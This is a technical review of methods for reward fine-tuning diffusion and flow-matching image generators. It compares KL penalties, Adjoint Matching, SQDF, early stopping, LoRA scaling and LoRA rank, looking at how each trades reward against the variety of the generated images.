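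This is the best evidence here that a KL penalty can work, since the runs at 0.1 and 10 used the same method and amount of training, and reward models from outside the training scored the results. But the test prompts were also the training prompts. The penalty kept the model from drawing the same thing for *different* prompts, but the test would not have caught a model that drew the same cat every time for "cat" and the same dog every time for "dog". The runs were also matched on length of training rather than on reward, so the comparison can't show whether the heavily penalized model would have looked as good at the aesthetic score that the lightly penalized one reached.

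For their other runs, which trained on HPSv2 or PickScore, Deng and colleagues set the penalty weight between 0.000003 and 0.00003. These runs include the training on more than 100,000 prompts, where PRDP stayed stable and DDPO broke down. Such small weights made the penalty negligible. Differences in HPSv2 are small (tuning raised the average on the training prompts from 0.27 to 0.32), but dividing a gap of 0.01 by even the largest weight, 0.00003, gives over 300. PRDP's regression target and clipping together kept it stable. Clipping limits only how much the model changes in each round of updates, so over many rounds it can still move far from the base model.

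### Finding the weight

A developer has to choose the KL weight before training. Jena and colleagues measured what that involves. They added a penalty to DRaFT, in the simplified form

$$\lambda\sum_t\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t,c)\|^2 ,$$

and trained with $\lambda$ at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, for two generators (Stable Diffusion 1.4 and XL) and two rewards (PickScore and HPSv2).

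The two generators needed very different weights. Stable Diffusion XL made good images at 10, and lower weights did not improve them. Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at 10, and training only a LoRA correction did not prevent this. It did best at 0.1. The two networks differ mainly in size, so a weight that works for one generator is a poor guide even for a similar one. Each setting took 32 H100 GPU-hours, so the full grid of eight weights, two generators and two rewards comes to about 1,000 GPU-hours.

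The breakdown of Stable Diffusion 1.4 under a heavy penalty is surprising, because training starts at the base model, where the penalty is zero, and the optimum at a high penalty weight is nearly the base model. The breakdown must therefore come from the optimization process.

Weights from different papers are also hard to compare. Jena and colleagues drop the factor $b_t^2/2s_t^2$. The implementation printed in *PRDP* averages the log-ratios over the 50 steps, while the formula sums them. This difference alone makes a weight of 10 in the code equivalent to 0.2 in the formula. The meaning of the penalty also depends on the sampler. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, Jena and colleagues used DDIM, which in its deterministic form has zero variance at each step. The exact KL divergence between two such steps is infinite whenever the predictions differ. The squared difference still measures distance from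 the base model, but it no longer bounds a KL divergence.

### What the penalty holds on to

Jena and colleagues have two other objections to the penalty. The first is that it applies to the whole denoising process. Penalizing every step makes sense for a language model, because every word is part of the answer, but in a diffusion model only the last step produces the final picture. Jena and colleagues argue that the early steps decide the kind of picture and the late steps fill in detail, so a penalty meant to protect variety should be strong early and weak late. Otherwise, it gives up reward in the late steps for little gain in variety.

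The exact KL divergence is even worse in this respect than an equal penalty on all steps. In the original diffusion sampler, the factor $b_t^2/2s_t^2$ is largest in the last, almost noise-free steps, so the KL divergence penalizes the same difference in predicted noise most heavily there.

But their sweep is a weak test of this objection. They compute the gradients of both the reward and the penalty through only the last $K$ denoising steps, and all their experiments use $K=1$. The penalty therefore acted directly on only the final step, where by their own argument it is least useful, and affected earlier steps only because all steps share the same weights. DPOK's penalty acts at every step and might have kept more variety for the same reward.

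The other objection is that the penalty discourages the model from correcting the base model's faults, a problem Jena and colleagues call reference mismatch. If people prefer a style that the base model rarely produces, every move toward that style adds to the penalty, even if the images stay just as varied. In the earlier example with clouds of points, the KL divergence from the base model is 1.1 for the oil-painting model, whose cloud moved by 3 units without shrinking, and 1.8 for the collapsed model. The collapsed model gets the larger penalty, as it should. But if the style had shifted by 4 units, the divergence would be 2.0, and the model that lost no variety would get a larger penalty than the one that collapsed.

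One of Fan and colleagues' experiments looks like a counterexample, because the penalty did not stop tuning from correcting a fault in the base model. For the prompt "Four roses", the base model tended to draw whiskey-related images, since Four Roses is a brand of bourbon. After tuning, the model drew flowers, and its ImageReward rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

The penalty could not have done so at such a low weight. Suppose flowers made up 5% of the base model's images. If the tuned model draws only flowers, the divergence between its finished pictures and the base model's is $\log 20\approx3.0$. At a weight of 0.001, the penalty is 0.003 points of reward, against a gain of 1.64. At a weight of 1, the penalty would be 3.0 points, which is more than the gain. But the penalty is the same for switching to any kind of image that makes up 5% of the base model's output, whether the model corrects a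 fault by drawing roses instead of whiskey bottles or collapses by drawing only one rare sort of fox. If the reward gaps are similar, a weight low enough to allow the correction will also allow the collapse.

### Slower hacking or less of it?

The most recent objection comes from *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026), which trains a copy of the generator to predict the final reward from half-finished images, so that each denoising step gets its own feedback. With human-preference rewards, the tuned models fell back on a few recurring styles, colours and templates. Rewards that check something definite, such as whether the right objects are present, led to missing backgrounds and repeated structures.

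A KL penalty made the reward rise more slowly, but when penalized and unpenalized runs reached comparable rewards, the reward hacking looked much the same. Liang and colleagues conclude that the penalty mainly slows the optimization and doesn't fix a flawed reward.

There is a simple case in which this is exactly true. Imagine a learner that can adjust the probability of every picture separately. It raises the logarithm of each probability at a rate equal to the picture's reward, then rescales so that the total stays 1. After training for a time $\tau$, its distribution is proportional to $p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{\tau r(x)}$. This is the tilted distribution for a KL weight of $1/\tau$, although the learner has no penalty. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the rate becomes $r(x)-\beta\log\big(p(x)/p_{\text{base}}(x)\big)$, and the distribution at time $\tau$ is proportional to

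$$p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{k r(x)},\qquad k=\frac{1-e^{-\beta\tau}}{\beta}.$$

Both learners go through the same series of distributions, but the penalized one moves more slowly and converges to the distribution at $k=1/\beta$. In the fox example, an average reward of 5.71 corresponds to 58% oil paintings. The unpenalized learner reaches this mixture at time 3.3, and a learner with a KL weight of 0.1 reaches the same mixture at time 4.1. With a weight of 0.3, the learner approaches this mixture but never passes it, so the penalty protects variety only by capping the reward.

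Real generators don't learn this way, because one change to the weights affects many pictures at once. Runs with and without a penalty can also differ for at least one known reason. Sinha and colleagues described a drift toward one of several tied outcomes, and a penalty counteracts that drift. A penalized model could therefore be more varied than an unpenalized one at the same average reward.

The image experiments don't yet show how much this matters. Liang and colleagues' comparison is qualitative and concerns hacking, so it could have missed a difference in the spread across seeds. PRDP's success at a weight of 10 fits their view, since a run that goes more slowly or stops sooner would also do less damage in 250 rounds. The green rabbit example fits it less well, because the penalized model had a high ImageReward and produced better-looking pictures, but that was a single prompt. In Kang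 and colleagues' limited-budget runs, the penalty did not keep the pictures true to their prompts. On this evidence, a developer who adds a penalty can expect less reward for the same training. It is much less certain that the model will also be more varied than an unpenalized one with the same reward.

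## Why can a KL-penalized model still miss the distribution it aims at?

The penalties in the previous section compare the tuned model with the base model at each denoising step. They leave out the starting noise because both models draw it from the same Gaussian. Tuning therefore can't make a promising starting noise more likely, only change what happens afterwards. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) showed that, as a result, even a perfectly trained model can miss the tilted distribution, the reweighted version of the base model that KL-penalized tuning should produce.

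### One starting noise at a time

For any single starting noise $x_T$, penalized training looks for the best distribution of images that the model can reach from there. The derivation of the tilted distribution applies to each $x_T$ separately:

$$p^*(x_0\mid x_T)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(x_0\mid x_T)\,e^{r(x_0)/\beta}}{Z(x_T)},\qquad Z(x_T)=\mathbb E_{\text{base}}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\mid x_T\big].$$

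The total $Z$ now depends on the starting noise. If the base model mostly makes high-scoring pictures from some $x_T$, then $Z(x_T)$ is large, and dividing by it cancels the advantage. Averaging over all starting noises gives the distribution of finished images:

$$p^*(x_0)=p_{\text{base}}(x_0)\,e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\;\mathbb E_{\text{base}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{Z(x_T)}\,\Big|\,x_0\Big].$$

In the tilted distribution, the last factor would be the same for every image, but here it is smaller for images that come from promising starting noises, so the model produces those images too rarely.

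In the fox example, suppose the starting noise already decides whether the base model makes a painting (30% of the time) or a photograph or cartoon (70%). The penalized model can then turn watercolours into oil paintings, but not photographs into paintings.

| | Photo | Cartoon | Watercolour | Oil | Average reward | Effective number of kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution, KL weight 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 5.71 | 3.0 |
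| Penalized optimum, KL weight 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 5.34 | 3.5 |
| Tilted distribution, KL weight 1.33 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 5.34 | 3.9 |

At the same KL weight, the biased model is *more* varied than the tilted distribution, because it has gained less reward. The bias still worsens the trade-off between reward and variety in this example, since a tilted distribution with a higher KL weight gets the same reward with more variety.

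In the extreme case, the sampler adds no noise after the start, so each starting noise leads to exactly one image. There is then nothing to reweight, and the formula gives back the base model whatever the reward. The bias also affects PRDP, whose regression assumes a single $Z$ for all routes from one prompt. This assumption is exact only if $Z(x_T)$ is the same for every starting noise.

### Tuning the starting noise as well

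The formula suggests a remedy. If the generator used each starting noise in proportion to $Z(x_T)$, the two factors would cancel and the images would follow the tilted distribution. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, had already built a method on this idea, and *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) worked out its theory more rigorously and extended it to penalties other than the KL divergence. The method has three stages:

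1. Generate images with the base model and train a network to predict the final reward from the starting noise.
2. Train a second diffusion process to produce starting noises, favouring those with a high predicted reward.
3. Tune the image generator with a KL penalty, using starting noises from the second process.

$Z(x_T)$ is an average of $e^{r/\beta}$, which is numerically unstable when $\beta$ is small, so Uehara and colleagues recommend predicting the reward $r$ itself in the first stage. This gives the right answer only if rewards are distributed around their average in the same way for every starting noise.

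The clearest test of the full method, which combines a KL penalty with learned starting noise, used eight-letter DNA sequences whose true reward, binding strength to a human protein, was known. Without the penalty or the learned noise, the generator produced only one sequence, which scored 1.0 on the reward model but 0.76 on the true reward. The full method scored 0.99 on the reward model and 0.88 on the true reward, compared with 0.99 and 0.84 for a policy gradient with a KL penalty. In a run of the full method with a lower KL weight, two sequences differed by 2.5 edits on average, compared with 2.2 for the policy gradient and 5.3 for the base model, so the method still lost more than half of the base model's variety. These comparisons don't show what the learned noise contributed, because the unpenalized version lacked both components and the policy gradient was a different training algorithm.

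### The memoryless schedule

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues make $Z(x_T)$ constant without changing the starting noise. If the finished image is independent of the starting noise, then $p_{\text{base}}(x_0\mid x_T)=p_{\text{base}}(x_0)$, so every starting noise has the same $Z$ and the formula reduces to the tilted distribution. They call a sampler with this independence memoryless.

A flow-matching model normally adds no noise during generation, but a developer can add some at each step and strengthen the denoising to compensate. The noisy images at each stage then have the same distribution as before, however much noise goes in. For the straight-line form of flow matching, with $t=1$ for pure noise and $t=0$ for the image, the memoryless noise level is

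$$\sigma(t)=\sqrt{\frac{2t}{1-t}} .$$

The amount of noise added during generation is infinite at the start and falls to zero at the end. With exactly this much noise, generation reverses a process that gradually mixes independent noise into an image until nothing of the image is left. The starting noise and the finished image are therefore independent.

Some samplers with even more noise are also memoryless, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only this schedule lets a developer tune the model with one sampler and then use it with any other, including the usual noiseless one. In a one-dimensional example, tuning with the memoryless schedule gave the tilted distribution, while a constant noise level gave the wrong one.

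The standard random sampler for diffusion models is already memoryless if its steps are small enough, so the bias mainly affects flow-matching models and diffusion models tuned with deterministic DDIM.

### Adjoint Matching

To train on this schedule, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues introduced an algorithm called Adjoint Matching. One round goes like this:

1. Generate images with the memoryless schedule and keep the noisy stages.
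2. Compute the gradient of the reward at each finished image and carry it back through the *base* model's denoising steps. This gives a vector $g_t$ for every stage, which points toward noisy images that lead to a higher reward.
3. Train the model by least squares to satisfy

$$v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-v_{\text{base}}(x_t,t,c)=-\frac{\sigma(t)^2}{2\beta}\,g_t .$$

The minus sign appears because the velocity $v$ points from image to noise. The KL penalty doesn't appear as a separate term, since $\beta$ already limits how far the target lies from the base model. An exact gradient of the penalized objective would pass through the tuned model in step 2 and include extra terms. These terms average to zero at the optimum, so leaving them out reduces noise in the training signal without moving the optimum.

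The experiments tuned a flow-matching model on ImageReward, with three runs per method and roughly equal training time. All methods used the memoryless schedule for tuning, and the table gives results for images generated without added noise. ClipScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, and the last column is the average squared DreamSim distance between images generated from the same prompt. The scales differ from those in other papers. "Continuous adjoint" and "discrete adjoint" are two older ways to compute the exact gradient of the same penalized objective.

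| Method | KL weight | ClipScore | HPSv2 | DreamSim variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 28.3 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| ReFL | none | 30.1 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT, last step only | none | 31.0 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT, all 40 steps | none | 30.1 | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| Adjoint Matching | 0.001 | 31.4 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching | 0.0004 | 31.6 | 24.1 | 39.9 |
| Adjoint Matching | 0.00008 | 31.7 | 24.5 | 37.2 |
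| Continuous adjoint | 0.00008 | 29.5 | 21.3 | 48.4 |
| Discrete adjoint | 0.00008 | 29.3 | 19.7 | 53.4 |

Adjoint Matching clearly beats ReFL and last-step DRaFT. With the lowest KL weight, it has about the same HPSv2 score as last-step DRaFT and 36% more variety. Its advantage over DRaFT with all 40 steps is much smaller. At an HPSv2 score of 24.1, Adjoint Matching has a variety of 39.9 and DRaFT has 36.5, with standard errors of 1.6 and 1.7, so the difference could be due to chance. However, Adjoint Matching's images match the prompts better.

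The KL weights are as small as DPOK's or smaller, so here too a model at the optimum would generate almost only its top-scoring pictures. But even at the lowest weight, the tuned model kept two thirds of the base model's variety. Training must have stopped well short of the optimum, so the proof that the optimum is unbiased has little bearing on the tuned model. The implementation also differs slightly from the theory. It caps the noise at the start, which is infinite in the theory, and adds extra noise near the end, because these changes made tuning much faster.

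### Scoring half-finished images

Kang and colleagues approach the same penalized objective from the individual denoising step. At the optimum, each step follows the base model's step, reweighted by how promising the next noisy image is:

$$p^*(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\propto p_{\text{base}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,e^{V(x_{t-1})/\beta},\qquad V(x_{t-1})=\beta\log\mathbb E_{\text{base}}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\mid x_{t-1}\big].$$

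The value $V$ summarizes the rewards of all the pictures the base model could still make from $x_{t-1}$, giving more weight to higher rewards. For the starting noise, it equals $\beta\log Z(x_T)$. The method is called soft Q-based diffusion fine-tuning (SQDF) because the value of taking a particular step is called a soft Q-function in reinforcement learning.

Training a network to predict $V$ is notoriously unstable. SQDF instead estimates the finished picture from $x_{t-1}$ in one jump and scores that, so $V(x_{t-1})\approx r(\hat x_0(x_{t-1}))$. The reward's gradient then reaches any single denoising step without passing through the whole chain. The approximation is crude, because one score replaces an average over many possible pictures. Early on, the usual one-step estimate is a blur of all of them. SQDF therefore makes the jump with a consistency model, a network trained to go from any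 noisy stage straight to a clean image. It also discounts the reward at early steps, which gives the loss

$$-\gamma^{\,t-1}\,r\big(\hat x_0(x_{t-1})\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_t ,$$

with $\gamma=0.9$ in the aesthetic-score runs. At the first of 50 denoising steps, the reward counts for only $0.9^{49}\approx0.006$ of its full value, while the penalty keeps its full weight. Relative to the reward, the penalty is about 175 times heavier at the first step than at the last. Jena and colleagues had argued for just such a penalty, strong early and weak late. The discount does change the optimum, however, so even a perfectly trained SQDF model would not sample from the tilted distribution. A third addition is a replay buffer, which stores noisy images from earlier rounds for reuse.

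In the aesthetic-score comparison where DDPO, ReFL and DRaFT lost variety, Kang and colleagues found that SQDF kept more of it, as measured by both LPIPS and DreamSim. Its images also fitted the prompts better, as measured by ImageReward and HPSv2. DDPO and DRaFT still did not match SQDF on most measures when a KL penalty was added, though the comparison covers only three KL weights per method.

They give exact figures for two other experiments. One tuned the larger Stable Diffusion XL. The other is the limited-budget test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the penalized baselines were a policy gradient and SEIKO. SEIKO backpropagates through a learned copy of the reward.

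| Experiment | Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | LPIPS | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | Base model | 5.45 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| | DRaFT, last step only | 7.18 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| | SQDF | 7.86 | 1.21 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Limited budget | Policy gradient with KL | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| | SEIKO with KL | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| | SQDF | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

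On Stable Diffusion XL, SQDF beats DRaFT on the trained reward and every other metric. Its lead over SEIKO in the limited-budget test is larger, but SQDF ran with a KL weight of 1 and SEIKO with 0.01, so some of the gap may come from the heavier penalty rather than a better method.

### Did removing the bias help?

The last three rows of the Adjoint Matching table are a fairly clean test of optimization. They share the same unbiased target, noise schedule and KL weight, and differ mainly in the algorithm, though the discrete adjoint also needed half the learning rate to stay stable. HPSv2 rose by 1.8 points over the base model with the discrete adjoint, 3.5 with the continuous adjoint and 6.6 with Adjoint Matching, so most of the reward gain depends on the optimizer. The two weaker optimizers kept more variety, but probably just because they had moved less from the base model.

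That table has no matching test of the bias, because DRaFT and ReFL also trained on the memoryless schedule. The one-dimensional example shows that the bias is real, but not how much it reduces variety in an image generator.

SQDF's results also favour optimization as the explanation. SQDF and DDPO with a KL penalty both used the standard random sampler, which has little bias to remove, but SQDF did better. Its advantage must come from something else, such as the reward gradients, the discount or the replay buffer. Of these, the discount seems to matter most for variety. Without it, the aesthetic score eventually rose higher, but alignment and variety dropped sharply. The other additions had smaller effects. Removing the buffer raised the aesthetic score from 7.87 to 8.06 and lowered DreamSim variety from 0.58 to 0.56, while removing the consistency model lowered the score to 7.10 and raised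 variety to 0.62. Both changes trade reward against variety, so they don't show that either component improves the trade-off itself.

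## Can stopping early or scaling down the learned change do as well?

Some of the penalized models described so far, such as Domingo-Enrich and colleagues', probably kept variety mainly because training ended long before the optimum. This suggests that a developer could leave out the penalty and train less. A developer can also train for longer and then undo part of the change to the model.

Early stopping is a choice among checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a training program saves at regular intervals. Each checkpoint is a working generator, and later ones usually have a higher reward and less variety. LoRA scaling starts from a single checkpoint, normally the last, and multiplies the learned change by a factor $s$ between 0 and 1:

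$$W=W_0+s\,BA .$$

Setting $s=0$ gives the base model, and $s=1$ gives the tuned model. The factor applies to the product $BA$, so multiplying both $A$ and $B$ by 0.75 would shrink the change to 56% instead of 75%.

Both methods need only one training run, while each KL weight needs a separate one. With LoRA scaling, a user can also set $s$ to any value and change it from one image to the next.

### An ideal case in which all three agree

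If the idealized learner described earlier trains without a penalty for a time $\tau$, it ends at the tilted distribution for a KL weight of $1/\tau$. Stopping it early is therefore the same as using a heavier KL penalty.

A similar argument covers LoRA scaling. Suppose the network's noise prediction responds linearly to the learned change. The scaled model then predicts

$$(1-s)\,\epsilon_{\text{base}}+s\,\epsilon_\theta .$$

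Near the end of denoising, the predicted noise is proportional to the gradient of the logarithm of the image's probability density. Averaging two predictions therefore averages two log-densities, which gives a distribution proportional to $p_{\text{base}}^{1-s}\,p_\theta^{\,s}$. If the tuned model follows the tilted distribution for KL weight $\beta$, this becomes

$$p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{s\,r(x)/\beta},$$

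which is the tilted distribution for the heavier weight $\beta/s$. At noisier steps this is only an approximation, and real networks aren't linear in their weights, but it gives a rough idea of what to expect.

The table shows it applied to the fox example, starting from the collapsed model with a KL weight of 0.1. The idealized learner reaches this model at time 10 without a penalty.

| LoRA factor, or share of the training time | Equivalent KL weight | Share of oil paintings | Average reward | Effective number of kinds |
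|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 5.99 | 1.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 5.97 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.88 | 1.9 |
| 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 5.71 | 3.0 |

Removing a quarter of the learned change barely lowers the reward, but it also restores almost no variety. The developer has to remove two thirds of the change to get back to three kinds of fox. The right scaling factor therefore depends on how much variety the model has lost.

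In this ideal case, the three methods can produce exactly the same set of models. Any real advantage of one over another must come from how actual training differs from the ideal case.

### DRaFT's comparison

Clark and colleagues compared early stopping, LoRA scaling and a KL penalty on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and LoRA scaling worked best. They trained on HPSv2 for 10,000 steps, using a variant of last-step DRaFT that adds fresh noise to each finished image twice, denoises it again and sums the gradients. They then scored the images with PickScore, reasoning that a model overfitted to one reward will do worse on another. For early stopping they evaluated checkpoints from throughout the run, for LoRA scaling they tried factors below 1, and for the KL penalty they trained separate models with different penalty weights.

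They don't explain why scaling down the learned change beat early stopping. One possible reason is the learning rate, which in these long runs stayed constant for the first 100 steps and fell to a tenth of its initial value by the end. An early checkpoint comes straight after large updates, each based on only 16 images. The final weights have had thousands of smaller updates to average out the resulting random errors, and scaling down the learned change keeps that benefit.

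This is limited evidence about variety, because neither score measures it. The two reward models may also share some weaknesses, since both are tuned versions of the same large CLIP network. Even so, gains on one carry over only partly to the other. In a separate test, training on PickScore raised the HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.287, about a fifth of the gain from training on HPSv2 itself.

The comparison also put the KL penalty at a disadvantage, because Clark and colleagues computed it only at the last denoising step, when the kind of picture is already settled. Jena and colleagues, who did measure variety, found that the KL penalty seemed to do better than LoRA scaling on models trained on HPSv2 and worse on models trained on PickScore.

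Clark and colleagues trained their showcase model on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score, then multiplied the LoRA weights by 0.75 to reduce overfitting. They describe their unscaled models, each trained on a single reward, as less diverse and less photorealistic. The scaling may have helped, but the showcase model also had a different reward and training algorithm, so the comparison can't show how much.

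### Is LoRA scaling a penalty on the weights?

Clark and colleagues proposed LoRA scaling because it worked. Jena and colleagues later justified it theoretically, arguing that a scaled model is the optimum of a penalized objective. Let $f(\theta)$ be the negative of the average reward, so training minimizes $f$, and let $\theta^*=\theta_{\text{base}}+\Delta$ be the weights after training, where $\Delta$ is the learned change.

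1. Assume that training has reached a minimum of $f$ and that $f$ is shaped like a bowl around it. The slope at the minimum is zero, so near it
$$f(\theta)\approx f(\theta^*)+(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*),$$
where the matrix $H$ describes how steeply the bowl curves in each direction.
2. Add a penalty for distance from the base weights, measured with the same matrix:
$$a\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{base}})^\top H\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{base}}).$$
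3. Set the gradient of the sum to zero:
$$H\big[(\theta-\theta^*)+a\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{base}})\big]=0 .$$
4. Solve for the weights:
$$\theta=\theta_{\text{base}}+\frac{1}{1+a}\,\Delta .$$

A penalty of strength $a$ thus corresponds to a LoRA factor of $1/(1+a)$, and $a=1/3$ gives the showcase model's factor of 0.75. To check this, let $G$ be the total gain in reward from tuning. If the bowl shape holds as far back as the base model, a model scaled by $s$ loses $G(1-s)^2$ of the reward and incurs a penalty of $\tfrac13 G s^2$. The sum is $0.33G$ at $s=1$, $0.25G$ at $s=0.75$ and $0.33G$ at $s=0.5$, so it is lowest at 0.75. The scaled model keeps $1-0.25^2$, or 94%, of the gain.

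The assumption that training has reached a minimum is doubtful, because developers usually stop after a fixed number of steps, and early stopping matters because the reward is still rising. If the slope at the saved weights isn't zero, the penalized optimum lies on the line from the base model to the minimum training was heading for, and that line may not pass through the saved weights. The bowl shape is doubtful too. For factors near 1, it only has to hold close to the tuned model, but a factor of 0.5 requires it to hold halfway back to the base model.

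The fox example breaks both assumptions. As the tilt grows, the average reward rises faster and faster, then levels off toward 6.0 without reaching it, so $f$ has no minimum and isn't bowl-shaped near the base model. The formula still predicts the reward fairly well. In the table, the model keeps 97% of the gain at a factor of 0.75, compared with a predicted 94%, and 84% at a factor of 0.5, compared with a predicted 75%.

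A more serious limitation is the penalty itself, which Jena and colleagues' lemma describes as an ordinary squared ($L_2$) penalty, although their proof uses the matrix $H$. With an ordinary squared penalty, the change in each direction in weight space would be multiplied by $h/(h+a)$, where $h$ is the curvature in that direction. At $a=1/3$, the model would keep 90% of the change in a direction with curvature 3 but only 25% in one with curvature 1/9. Shrinking everything by the same factor is optimal only if the penalty weights each direction by how strongly it affects the reward. Such a penalty is zero for a change that removes variety without affecting the reward, so the derivation gives no reason to expect LoRA scaling to protect variety.

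### Does a lower rank preserve variety?

LoRA also has a rank, which the developer sets before training. With rank $r$, the correction $BA$ can respond to only $r$ independent patterns in a layer's input and add only $r$ to its output. This limits the kinds of change a layer can make, but not their size, so even a rank-1 correction can push all the images toward one style if it adds the same pattern for every seed.

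Clark and colleagues used rank 8 for small experiments and 32 for large ones. Liu and colleagues used rank 8 and alpha 16 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and rank 32 and alpha 64 for the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Most LoRA programs multiply $BA$ by alpha divided by the rank, which is 2 in both cases. Unlike LoRA scaling, this multiplier applies during training, so the training can adapt to it. Because the multiplier depends on the rank, an experiment that raises the rank but keeps alpha fixed also lowers the multiplier.

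Few experiments vary the rank in reward tuning. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) tried ranks 4, 6, 8 and 10 with two versions of its method, and the average reward for each version varied by less than half a point (70.6 to 71.0 and 71.5 to 71.8). The comparison covers a narrow range of ranks and includes no figures for variety.

*Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) tests a wider range of ranks on SANA-Sprint, a generator that needs only one to four denoising steps. It uses GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number and colours. After direct reward tuning, one-step images fit the prompt worst at the lowest rank, scoring 0.59 at rank 8, 0.65 at rank 16, 0.68 at rank 64 and 0.67 at rank 128. Tuning lowered the score from 0.72 to 0.66 for two-step images and from 0.73 to 0.62 for four-step images, which the paper attributes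 to overfitting on the reward. GenEval checks images one at a time, so these results don't show how rank affects variety either.

*Preserving Product Fidelity in Large Scale Image Recontextualization with Diffusion Models* (2025) compared ranks directly, but it tuned a generator without a reward, to draw a particular desk in new scenes. With rank 1, the model learned the desk in far fewer steps but placed it in simpler, less varied scenes, and eventually it reproduced the training images whatever the prompt. With rank 64, it learned more slowly and kept more variety. This contradicts the intuition that a lower rank keeps a model closer to the base, but the evidence is a visual comparison for one product. Because the model learned at different speeds, it is also hard to separate the effect of rank from the effect of training time.

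In September 2026, *Understanding LoRA Rank Trade-offs in Diffusion Model Fine-Tuning* noted that controlled evidence on rank was still lacking for diffusion tuning in general. For now, there is no good reason to lower the rank in the hope of preserving variety.

### Does the damage begin early in training?

Early stopping makes most sense if a model improves first and overfits later. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that part of the problem begins at the start of training. Systems trained by reinforcement learning tend to overfit to their first experiences, which is called primacy bias. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of it in their own policy-gradient method.

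The method trains a small network, the critic, alongside the generator. At each denoising step, the critic predicts the final reward from the half-finished image, and the step gets credit for the amount by which the actual reward exceeds the prediction. Some of the critic's neurons are dormant, meaning they output zero for every image. The share of dormant neurons rose slowly during training, and neurons that became dormant stayed dormant.

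Zhang and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic score and tracked ImageReward as an outside check. In separate runs they gave new random weights to different groups of the critic's neurons at regular intervals (every ten rounds of training in their final method):

- Resetting the dormant neurons made the overfitting worse.
- Resetting all the neurons also made it worse, though by less.
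- Resetting only the active neurons reduced it, and did so more effectively than a KL penalty.

They conclude that active neurons carry the bias toward early experience, while dormant ones limit how much the critic fits the reward's flaws. They compared the runs at equal aesthetic scores, so slower training alone doesn't explain the benefit of resetting active neurons.

The resets clearly affect overfitting, but the link to early experience is an inference, because no run changed what the generator or the critic was trained on at the start. Another result fits the explanation poorly. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the critic's activation function with one that almost never outputs exactly zero, the tuned model did even better on PickScore. If they still counted every neuron with a nonzero output as active, that run must have reset practically the whole critic, which had made results worse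 before.

A comparison of two versions of DDPO bears more directly on early stopping. One version made 2 weight updates per round, and the other made 100 with a lower learning rate. The second gained reward faster but overfitted more, even at the same aesthetic score. Two checkpoints with equal reward can therefore differ in quality, depending on how they were trained.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pictures from models with aesthetic scores of about 7. DDPO produced photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for the prompts "shark" and "fish". AlignProp, a direct reward backpropagation method similar to DRaFT, gave every picture the same style. Zhang and colleagues' own method varied the style and background. But they made all the pictures with the same random seed, so the comparison shows differences between prompts and can't show whether a model would produce a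 different shark from another seed.

### When to stop

The trained reward is a poor guide to when to stop, because it often keeps rising while the pictures get worse or more alike. Zhang and colleagues report that the developers of DDPO and AlignProp relied on inspecting the images during training, which doesn't scale to many runs or thousands of prompts.

A second reward model can replace some of this inspection, though it still can't detect collapse. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* trained DDPO on PickScore and scored the images with several preference models every 200 steps until the reward collapsed. The best results came late, at 1,200 and 1,400 steps, so stopping at the first sign of a changed style would have missed real improvement.

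Automatic stopping rules have the same weakness. *KINESYS* (2026), which tunes a LoRA for a single image-editing task, trains for at least 50 steps, then stops once a smoothed score has stayed more than 0.3 below its peak for three steps in a row, and restores the best saved LoRA. This works only if the score eventually falls. *KINESYS* compares checkpoints by making one image from each, always from the same noise, and a single image can't reveal collapse. For language models, *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) ranks checkpoints by their training reward on the examples the model is least certain about. This needs no extra test data, but the reward it uses is also an average of individual scores.

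Researchers who compare methods often choose checkpoints by reward and then measure variety. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) checks the reward every 10 training steps and selects the first checkpoint to reach a fixed threshold. Each selected model then generates 64 images for each of 256 prompts per test set, using the same 64 seeds as the other models. Liu and colleagues compare the variety of checkpoints with about equal reward, and the reward of checkpoints with about equal variety. These protocols make comparisons fairer, but they don't establish how much reward a developer should aim for.

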